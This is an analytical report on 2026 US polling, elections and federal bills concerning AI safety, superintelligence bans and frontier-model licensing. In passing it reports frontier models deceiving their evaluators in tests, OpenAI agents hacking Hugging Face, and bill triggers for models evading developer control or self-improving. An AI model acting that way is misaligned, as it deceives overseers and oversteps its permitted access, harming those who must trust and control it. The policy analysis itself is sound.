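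Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, said the statement was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, it is close to what the 34% wanted and to AIPI's item on not building smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it, which 82% agreed with. The second condition, public buy-in, is more unusual because it makes public opinion part of the test for lifting the prohibition. The statement doesn't say how anyone would measure it, and the AIPI poll shows why that would be difficult.

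### Three choices, one sample

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute offered likely voters three options for regulating AI, two at a time. The first was no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity. The second was guardrails, meaning mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models. The third was a ban on building systems more powerful than existing ones "for the time being", until research proved them safe.

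| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

In AIPI's polling, 63% of voters supported the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was guardrails, although the ban was described in almost the same words both times. Depending on which result it cited, a newspaper could accurately report that voters support an AI ban by nearly four to one or oppose it by three to one.

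The three results are consistent with a ranking of guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. Nobody had to rank all three options, but the figures limit what those rankings could have been. At most 21% chose the ban both times it appeared, at most 8% chose no regulation both times, and between 44% and 66% chose guardrails both times. Guardrails are therefore probably the first choice of about half of voters or more, and the ban is mostly a second choice.

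All three party groups ranked guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. Democrats' support for the ban depended most on the alternative, with 73% choosing it over no regulation and 26% choosing it over guardrails. Among Republicans, the shares were 56% and 18%. Fewer than half of any group preferred no regulation to the ban, or the ban to guardrails, although opponents of a ban sometimes treat it as a left-wing idea.

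AIPI interprets the 63% as a refusal to leave AI unregulated rather than a call for prohibition. That seems right, but the same caution applies to the 78% for guardrails, because the alternative in that question was also to leave AI unregulated. The 66% is better evidence of support for guardrails because those voters chose them over another form of strict control.

Supporters of a ban could object that AIPI made guardrails sound too effective. It told respondents that models would have to include guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control. Many signatories of the FLI statement believe nobody knows how to build such guardrails for superintelligence. If they are right, no company could meet the requirement, and a law that strictly enforced it might work much like a ban. A fairer test would tell some respondents that experts disagree about whether guardrails would work.

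The wording also favored the ban in some ways. The proposed ban was temporary, and AIPI did not mention medical advances that it might delay or the possibility that China would keep building. The winning option came second in the published version of each question, which may have helped it slightly, but order effects are usually much smaller than the 42-point difference in support for the ban.

Other pollsters found the same preference for rules over prohibition. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, found that 62% preferred letting AI progress with required testing over a ban, close to AIPI's 66% for guardrails. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on September 18, 2026, found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also optimistic about scientific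 advances from AI.

The CBS poll is useful partly because it came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, while AIPI's poll came before. The hack could have pushed people toward a ban, but CBS still found no majority for stopping AI altogether. However, people who want to slow AI in general may also want to ban superintelligence, so the CBS result doesn't settle how people feel about the narrower ban.

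### What the Sanders and Casar bill would do

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The sponsors published the bill's text on September 23.

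The sponsors argued that the bill would hold companies to their own commitments. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Casar said cutting-edge AI was less regulated than the average food truck.

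The bill has four main parts:

- A permanent ban on superintelligence, which includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.
- A ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence.
- A pause on advanced AI development until the government has safety rules in place.
- A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would write those rules, review companies' plans before development and approve advanced systems before release.

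The bill lists six precursor traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, even if a company used the system only internally.

People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence. The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

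Which systems the bill would ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would call a system that only matches humans artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserve "superintelligence" for something well beyond it. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might qualify as AGI. News reports on the final text describe the threshold as exceeding human ability, so the sponsors may have raised it.

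### Whether the bill would ban existing AI

Even with a higher threshold for superintelligence, the list of precursor traits could cover AI that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this objection by quoting the sponsors' press release, in which they said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason also points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

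The objection looks strong based on the text. The listed traits also include deceiving humans, and AIPI notes that frontier models have already deceived their evaluators in controlled tests. A regulator could interpret the traits narrowly, for example by deciding that a model "automates" research only if it does the whole job without people. But a company that could be dissolved, and employees who could go to prison, would be unwise to rely on a narrow interpretation.

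Supporters have replied that the definitions don't need to be perfect. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to Congress, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that laws often regulate categories that need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that superintelligence is a vague term, but it doesn't address Reason's complaint that the precursor list is too broad.

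The sponsors could better answer that they mean to cover some existing systems because they think those systems are already dangerous. The department's power to supervise the removal of abilities suggests that a company could sometimes fix a model instead of scrapping it. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed excitement about possible medical breakthroughs. But removing a model's ability to speed up AI research would be hard without also removing much of its programming skill, one of the main things customers pay for.

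Several critics of the bill want strict AI regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who called for an AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023, was open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent, unilateral ban, arguing that it would leave the United States behind and that only Congress could undo it. He preferred a rule that would let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

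The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) rejected the idea of a ban. It argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, so banning it made no sense when policymakers were focused on affordability. AIPI's question about a ban did not mention either benefit.

### What people were told about the bill

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a poll on the bill on September 10, a week after the announcement. The sponsors didn't publish the text until September 23, so respondents can't have seen its final definitions or final list of precursor traits. A pollster could have described the pause, the new agency and the prison terms, which were all in the announcement.

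Voters asked whether they back a bill usually compare it with doing nothing, so the 68% is easier to compare with AIPI's 63% than with its 21%. A similar bill would probably do much worse if voters had to choose between it and mandatory standards. Respondents may also have liked the pause more than the permanent ban, or the new agency more than either, but a single question about a bill with four main parts can't show which parts they preferred.

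AIPI, CBS and FLI also finished their surveys before the text came out. Their questions described different policies.

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| FLI statement | Superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in |
| AIPI's ban option | Anything more powerful than existing AI | Until research proves it safe |
| The bill's ban | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait | Permanently |
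| The bill's pause | Advanced AI development | Until federal safety rules are in place |

The closest evidence on a permanent ban is the 30% in FLI's survey who said that superhuman AI should never be developed. The match is imperfect because FLI described a far more capable system than the bill's precursor clause requires. Someone who opposes building a machine that surpasses the best humans at nearly everything may still want to keep a model that helps programmers write AI software.

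In FLI's survey, 67% thought superhuman AI would be developed, and 23% thought technical limits or the government would prevent it. Many of those who wanted to stop it evidently expected it to be developed anyway.

### The bill's progress and a narrower ban

Employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. According to the same story, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that progressives saw the ban as a priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates, so the sponsors may have had aims beyond passing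 the bill soon.

By early December the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, had not become law. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

In November Casar began to promote a smaller measure. In a post on X, Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. In an interview released on November 11, Casar said that a "skinny bill" on this would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. The day before Casar's post, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

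A narrower ban would drop the new department and the general pause, and be easier to explain than six precursor traits. It could also fit alongside the federal bills that would pace AI development instead of prohibiting it. But it might keep the most difficult part of the original bill. When the interviewer asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to that bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The clause closest in meaning covers automating or greatly accelerating AI research, which the sponsors say current models can already automate.

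Neither AIPI nor FLI asked about such a ban. FLI asked whether AI systems "improving without human permission" would be a good reason not to develop human-level AI, and 59% said yes, the lowest figure among the six risks listed but only 5 points below the highest. Improvement "without human permission" is also more alarming than most of what AI companies do now, which is to have their researchers use AI to build the next model. A law would have to specify whether it banned that practice too.

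## The 2026 midterm elections and whether AI moved votes

The prospects of a bill like Sanders and Casar's depend partly on whether members of Congress expect voters to punish them for opposing it. The elections of November 3, 2026 gave them some evidence. Democrats won control of Congress, and committees funded by AI companies and investors spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaigns. But few voters put AI near the top of their concerns, and where AI did come up, they mostly heard about data centers or the committees' spending.

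### How much voters cared

In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,793 adults which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. Answering in their own words, 2% mentioned technology or AI and 27% mentioned economic issues, while another 27% had no answer. Technology or AI tied with crime and came just ahead of education and the environment, so 2% is low but fairly normal for an issue other than the economy. Pew gave a second group of similar size a list of five issues that didn't include AI, and too few people wrote it in for Pew to report it separately.

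Polls that listed AI as an option had similar results. In a July survey of voters for the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% called AI the most important issue facing the country, and 4% ranked it first or second. In May, 1% of likely voters in competitive districts thought it should be Congress's top priority, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026).

AI's importance was rising, however. Blue Rose Research, pollster David Shor's firm, ranked it 29th of 39 issues in the spring, but Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI had gained more ground over the past year than any other issue and had overtaken guns, abortion and climate change. In the Puck survey, AI also ranked ahead of guns and abortion, but behind the environment.

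The worries Blue Rose recorded were mainly about work. Nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. If that is why AI is climbing the rankings, its rise adds little support for an off switch or a testing law, because neither would protect jobs.

Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to matter much either. When Punchbowl News asked them which three issues would be most important to voters in the midterms, 93% named inflation and the cost of living and 6% named AI or data centers, with almost no difference between the parties.

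Legislators have less reason to follow majority opinion on an issue that few voters base their vote on. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters and 80% of them support a testing law. If 2% of the supporters would switch their vote over it, a representative who opposes the law risks losing 1,600 votes. If 10% of the opponents would switch, a representative who supports it risks losing 2,000. Opposing the law is then safer, even though most voters want it. These percentages are invented, but gun control seems to work roughly this way.

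AI regulation has no obvious equivalent of gun owners, a large group of voters intensely opposed to new rules. Its most committed opponents are companies and investors, who have few votes but a lot of money.

Legislators may have reason to worry anyway. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that they also consider voters who aren't paying attention yet, because a future challenger could tell those voters about an unpopular vote. A representative who blocked a testing law might be attacked for it after an AI disaster. But a challenger needs a recorded vote to point to, and the best-known vote on AI regulation, the 2025 vote on the moratorium, went 99 to 1, so almost everyone who took part was on the same side.

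### Who spent the money

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The two main networks each had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors.

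Public First, its rival, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, though the gift can still free up other donors' money for campaigning.

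Both networks support some guardrails, including protections for children online, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The article says their biggest difference is over whether federal law should override state law. A candidate backed by Leading the Future therefore didn't necessarily oppose all regulation.

Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Michigan Public's June story gives a figure of more than $75 million, citing the research group OpenSecrets. The announced total may include pledges and money that doesn't appear in a federal committee's filings, so the lower figure is probably the safer estimate of what the network had in hand for federal races.

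Stan puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, based on a count by Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. It is hard to trace what some of the money paid for. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that one watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

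The advertisements did not always mention AI. In a Texas primary, American Mission, the network's Republican arm, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a candidate for the House. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was a line about his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but the advertisement gave voters no position on AI policy to endorse.

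This approach follows the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a huge fund for the 2024 elections and used it to reward allies and punish opponents in both parties. A committee like this can succeed without changing anyone's mind about its issue, as long as legislators notice that the candidates it supports win and the ones it opposes lose.

In *Election results*, White counts 88 seats where AI and cryptocurrency committees or donors had spent money in the primaries, and finds that they got the result they wanted in 80. This record can be misleading, because backing a safe incumbent is an easy way to win. Only 72% of the money went to the winning side, which suggests that the committees did worse in the expensive races.

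### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The most expensive of these races was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran to succeed retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future made Bores its first target. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary on June 23 effectively chose its next representative.

According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By those figures, Bores's allies outspent the opposing network by nearly two to one. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries in 2026, while Fortune (2026) puts the total at $27 million. The estimates probably include different groups.

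The money itself became an issue. In a debate on June 4, Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, said Bores was telling voters "half the story" by complaining about the AI company trying to defeat him without mentioning Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Both candidates favored regulation, but support from a company that also favored it had become a weakness for Bores.

Lasher beat Bores 39% to 35% with 85% of the votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, and George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of Trump, also lost. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

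Most reporters who covered the race did not conclude that the industry had beaten Alex Bores, the sponsor of an AI safety law. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) said the race was neither a simple case of AI money getting results nor a sign that future candidates would avoid pro-safety positions. The Verge's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called it a draw and said that Bores's popularity had surged after the attacks began.

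Local politics offers a better explanation. Lasher was seen as Nadler's protégé, according to AInauten News's summary of The Verge's report. West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* reports that the Democratic establishment, including Governor Hochul, backed him. New York Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who might have helped one of the other candidates, stayed out of the race (Strauss 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*).

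Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, so about 74% of the votes counted that night went to two supporters of the same AI law. A voter who cared only about AI regulation could reasonably have chosen either candidate, which makes the result very weak evidence of whether voters wanted regulation.

The spending may still have affected the result. The $8 million spent attacking Bores could have decided a race with a 4-point margin, and he might have finished well behind without the $15 million spent supporting him. These effects are hard to measure because exit polls rarely cover House primaries and nobody can observe the same race without the advertisements.

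Other legislators could conclude either that sponsoring an AI law can attract millions of dollars in attacks, or that it can bring even more money in support, along with national attention. Bot Mutiny quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

### The committees pull back

After June the networks became more cautious. Sledge's analysis of federal filings, published five days before the election, found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and reported still having $34 million left.

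Sledge takes this as a sign that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign spending, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Or Leading the Future may have mostly wanted access to the next Congress, in which case it made sense to spend on certain winners. Both explanations could be true. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

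### The Iowa and Ohio poll

*AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a poll taken two weeks before the election in two states with competitive Senate races. The results suggested that candidates could gain a lot by supporting AI safety. Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio from October 19 to 22. The margin of error was 4.4 points in each state.

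| | Iowa | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Pass reasonable AI safety measures, even if the US is not always first | 67% | 67% |
| Put innovation first, with fewer rules | 24% | 26% |
| Republicans who chose safety measures | 50% | 56% |
| Republicans who chose fewer rules | 39% | 38% |
| Support government safety testing before deployment | 85% | 87% |
| Support keeping the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands | 94% | 93% |
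| Trust Republicans more | 43% | 43% |
| Trust Democrats more | 43% | 39% |

Unlike Gallup and Quinnipiac, Inquire made people choose between safety and American leadership. More people chose safety than leadership, even among Republicans. But the wording favored safety. The question asked about "reasonable" measures, which few people oppose, and described the downside as not always being first, which is a much smaller loss than falling behind China would be.

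Support for government testing was at least 26 points higher than the 59% AIPI found nationally in June. AIPI's question included an objection from critics and a "not sure" option. The polls also covered different populations, but the gap is about the size one would expect from leaving out the critics' objection.

In each state in Inquire's poll, over 70% said that a Senate candidate's support for AI safety measures would make them more likely to vote for that candidate. Inquire concluded that candidates who oppose such measures "risk political backlash". The poll is limited evidence for that, because questions that ask about a single issue tend to exaggerate how much it matters. When Pew let people name their own issue in July, 2% named technology or AI. The share whose vote depends on AI is probably much closer to Pew's figure than to Inquire's.

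Inquire's memo doesn't name the poll's sponsor. The firm has a Republican background, so it probably didn't design the questions to embarrass Republicans, but the results would have pleased a sponsor who wanted Republican candidates to support AI safety.

### What happened in November

In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. This seems most plausible in the South Carolina and Ohio Senate races.

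In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, the most the industry spent on any competitive general-election race. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state Trump had carried by about 18 points two years earlier. The industry's spending may have made the nickname more convincing.

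In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator, Jon Husted. Brown had lost the state's other Senate seat in 2024 after Fairshake spent about $40 million against him. CBS News (2026) reports from its exit poll that data centers were a campaign issue and that people who opposed one in their community voted for Brown.

That finding is weak evidence that data centers changed votes. In the national exit polls, 76% of voters opposed a local data center. If opposition in Ohio was close to that, opponents made up most of the electorate, and a winning candidate would usually win most of their votes even if data centers had no effect. A better test would compare Brown's support among opponents and supporters of data centers, after accounting for party. Brown also led by a wide margin among younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was bad.

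Neither contest was mainly about human control of AI. A voter who turned against Graham over electricity bills or farmland was not expressing a view on pre-release testing, although a senator who won on either issue may find it easier to support testing.

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans backed by Public First's side also lost, which suggests that their party hurt them more than their views on AI did.

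Voters had many reasons to vote against Republicans in 2026. Trump's approval rating was 34% in Pew's July survey, and 42% of registered voters considered their vote for Congress a vote against the president, compared with 22% who considered it a vote for him. On election day, about 4 in 10 voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including AI.

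An issue can decide a vote only if the voter sees a difference between the candidates, and voters who did care about AI had trouble telling which party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll in September, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy, 23% agreed with Republicans and 22% agreed with Democrats. AI had the highest "neither" share of the 12 policy areas in the survey, well ahead of the budget deficit, at 33%.

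Inquire's results in Ohio fit this. Slightly more voters there trusted Republicans than Democrats, and two weeks later the state elected a Democrat.

### Whether AI changed any results

AI could have decided a few races even at this level of salience. If 2% of voters chose on AI alone and three quarters of them picked the same candidate, that candidate's margin would be 1 point larger than if they had split evenly. That is enough to win a very close race but far too small for an exit poll to detect. The 2% includes only voters who would put AI first, but an issue that someone ranks fifth can still decide between two candidates who seem equally good on the first four.

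AI may also have influenced votes through other issues. Before the election, Noah Daponte-Smith of the consultancy Eurasia Group predicted that AI would be "background music", adding to anxiety about the economy without dominating the campaign (GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*). A voter who blamed data centers for a high electricity bill would probably have named the economy as their main issue in an exit poll. Issue rankings would miss AI's influence on that vote, although the vote would still be more about prices than about who controls AI.

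Researchers could get better evidence by interviewing the same people before and after a campaign, or by comparing vote shifts in places with a planned data center and in similar places without one. To isolate the effect of AI safety, they could run a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between invented candidates with varying positions, and list each candidate's party. If a candidate's support for testing changed few choices when respondents also saw the party, legislators would have good reason to discount the 80% who favor testing.

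In *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reports a survey for the Rainey Center in which 81% of voters said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question combines regulation with jobs, and Blue Rose's results suggest that jobs may account for much of the interest. The question also doesn't specify what the plan should contain, so a plan to retrain workers and override state safety laws would qualify.

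## Licensing and the power to block a model in the federal bills of 2026

No federal law requires an AI company to get permission before it releases a frontier model. During 2026, members of Congress wrote several bills that would let the government stop a release, and one that would require government approval before a release. Licensing makes a release illegal until a regulator approves it, whereas a blocking power leaves it legal unless the government steps in. American law licenses new drugs and subjects cars to something like a blocking power, since carmakers certify their own cars and regulators can order a recall. If the regulator is slow, licensing keeps safe models off the market, while a blocking power lets dangerous ones be released.

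### Who the public wants in charge

In Verasight's June survey, 80% of adults would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. 45% were strongly in favor and 6% were strongly opposed. The question didn't specify who would find the risk, how large it had to be, or whether a company could appeal.

Fewer people, 49%, thought the government should generally have the final say in a safety dispute with a company, so at least 31% of the sample supported the power to block a known danger without going that far. Only 16% preferred to leave disputes to companies, so at least 15% must have supported the blocking power while being unsure who should usually decide.

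A survey in battleground states also found large support for a new federal agency for AI, but a question about creating an agency doesn't show whether people would prefer another kind of institution. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), of the policy research institute RAND, offered people a choice of institutions. They surveyed 2,000 adults through RAND's American Life Panel in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the US adult population.

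The researchers first asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% of respondents chose 6 or higher, and 48% chose 10. The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options, shown in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above.

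"None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of the people who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships. The US government and private firms had moderate support, and a foreign government and no oversight were the least popular choices.

The researchers also estimated how people's other views affected their choice. The table shows their results, converted into the change in the odds of choosing each option over "none of the above" for each extra point on a ten-point scale.

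| Option | Per point of importance given to monitoring | Per point of concern about China leading in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | +23% | No clear effect |
| US government | +12% | +14% |
| Public-private partnership | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Private firms | −9% | +11% |
| No oversight | −27% | No clear effect |
| Foreign government | −31% | No clear effect |

People who cared most about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational body and, to a lesser extent, the US government. People who worried about China were more likely to choose American institutions, including private firms. Many respondents had both concerns, since 72% rated their worry about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. Men and people with household incomes above $50,000 were more likely to choose either kind of partnership.

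The study is less informative about licensing than it may seem, because operating an AI system is a different job from approving one. People can trust federal inspectors to check an airline without wanting them to fly the planes. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion, but some respondents who chose it may have distrusted every institution on the list. Distrust would be a bigger problem for a licensing law than indecision, because a campaign for the law could win over undecided people more easily than distrustful ones.

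### Whether distrust weakens support for licensing

Polls by Fox News and CBS have found that few Americans trust the government to regulate AI, yet a federal power to block models has 80% support. One reason may be that the alternative is usually to trust the company. When Verasight asked whether the government or Anthropic could better judge a model's safety, people with an opinion chose the government by about two to one.

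The University of Maryland's survey is the best evidence that people can distrust federal officials and still support AI testing. In it, 69% found it convincing that officials might put their own bias into the tests, and 79% still favored them. Distrust may affect who people want to run the tests more than whether they want them, since Gallup found that people prefer independent experts to the government.

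Licensing is probably more vulnerable to distrust than a blocking power, because under licensing an official could keep a model off the market by doing nothing. An opponent of licensing could ask voters whether they want the other party's appointees to decide which AI they may use. No pollster seems to have tested that argument on a proposal to license frontier models.

Polls that ask about licensing itself are hard to find. Maryland's proposal came close because it barred programs that failed a test from general use, but it covered software for decisions such as loans and hiring. AIPI found 65% support for a formal safety review of advanced models before release. It did not specify whether a company could release a model before the review ended, which is the main difference between a review and a license.

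### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would license independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that check developers' work, rather than the models themselves. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee these organizations. The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to write several sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks.

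The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said the bill focuses on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill would give the government a lot of information. Developers would have to report theft of a model's weights, loss of control, some cases of a model deceiving its developer, and catastrophic harm. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a close reading of the bill on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of these four triggers require no harm, and that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. The bill would also create a public registry of large frontier developers, and Congress's own auditors would report every year on whether the verification industry was still independent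 of the companies it checked. But the post's main criticism is that the government could learn a lot and still be able to act only on large events.

Trahan's revised bill, released in November, added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bill would let the government block dangerous models, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider this lack of standards its main difference from the two bills that followed. Without a standard, a verifier can check whether a company did what it said it would, but has no federal rule for deciding whether that was enough.

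Stan reported that the Senate's September draft combined a blocking power with a duty of care for AI companies, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Courts usually decide what was reasonable after something has gone wrong, so the duty would work mainly through companies' fear of being sued. The blocking power would matter more before a release, but how much more depends on what the government would have to prove to block a model. The negotiators had not published a text that would settle this.

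### Anthropic's draft and the meaning of "imminent"

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, is much more specific about what the government would have to prove. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Officials would also have to make their case to a court, Stanciuc reported.

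The numerical thresholds closely follow California's SB 53, but the word "imminent" makes them much harder to meet before a release. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the possible harm would be far above the threshold. But a judge might not call it imminent until somebody was preparing to use the model that way, by which time the model might already be public.

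Independent evaluators would periodically test companies and their models. They would register with the Commerce Department but not need a license. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That rule would prevent the most direct conflict of interest, but evaluators who want to be hired again would still have a reason to avoid upsetting the client.

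Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. This could happen if a company cited the new threshold to refuse an informal government request for a delay. Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" it had been promoting since June.

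Anthropic's draft also shows why the 80% in Verasight's poll can't be counted as support for any particular bill. Verasight asked about a system that posed "a risk", while the draft would require an imminent disaster and a court case. Someone who supported the poll's version might find the draft far too weak, or might welcome its extra protection against political abuse.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

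Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only main frontier AI bill with a full licensing system. Developers would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model, and the regulator would rely on independent verification organizations for testing. This fits the polls fairly well, because the government would make the decision while outside experts did most of the testing.

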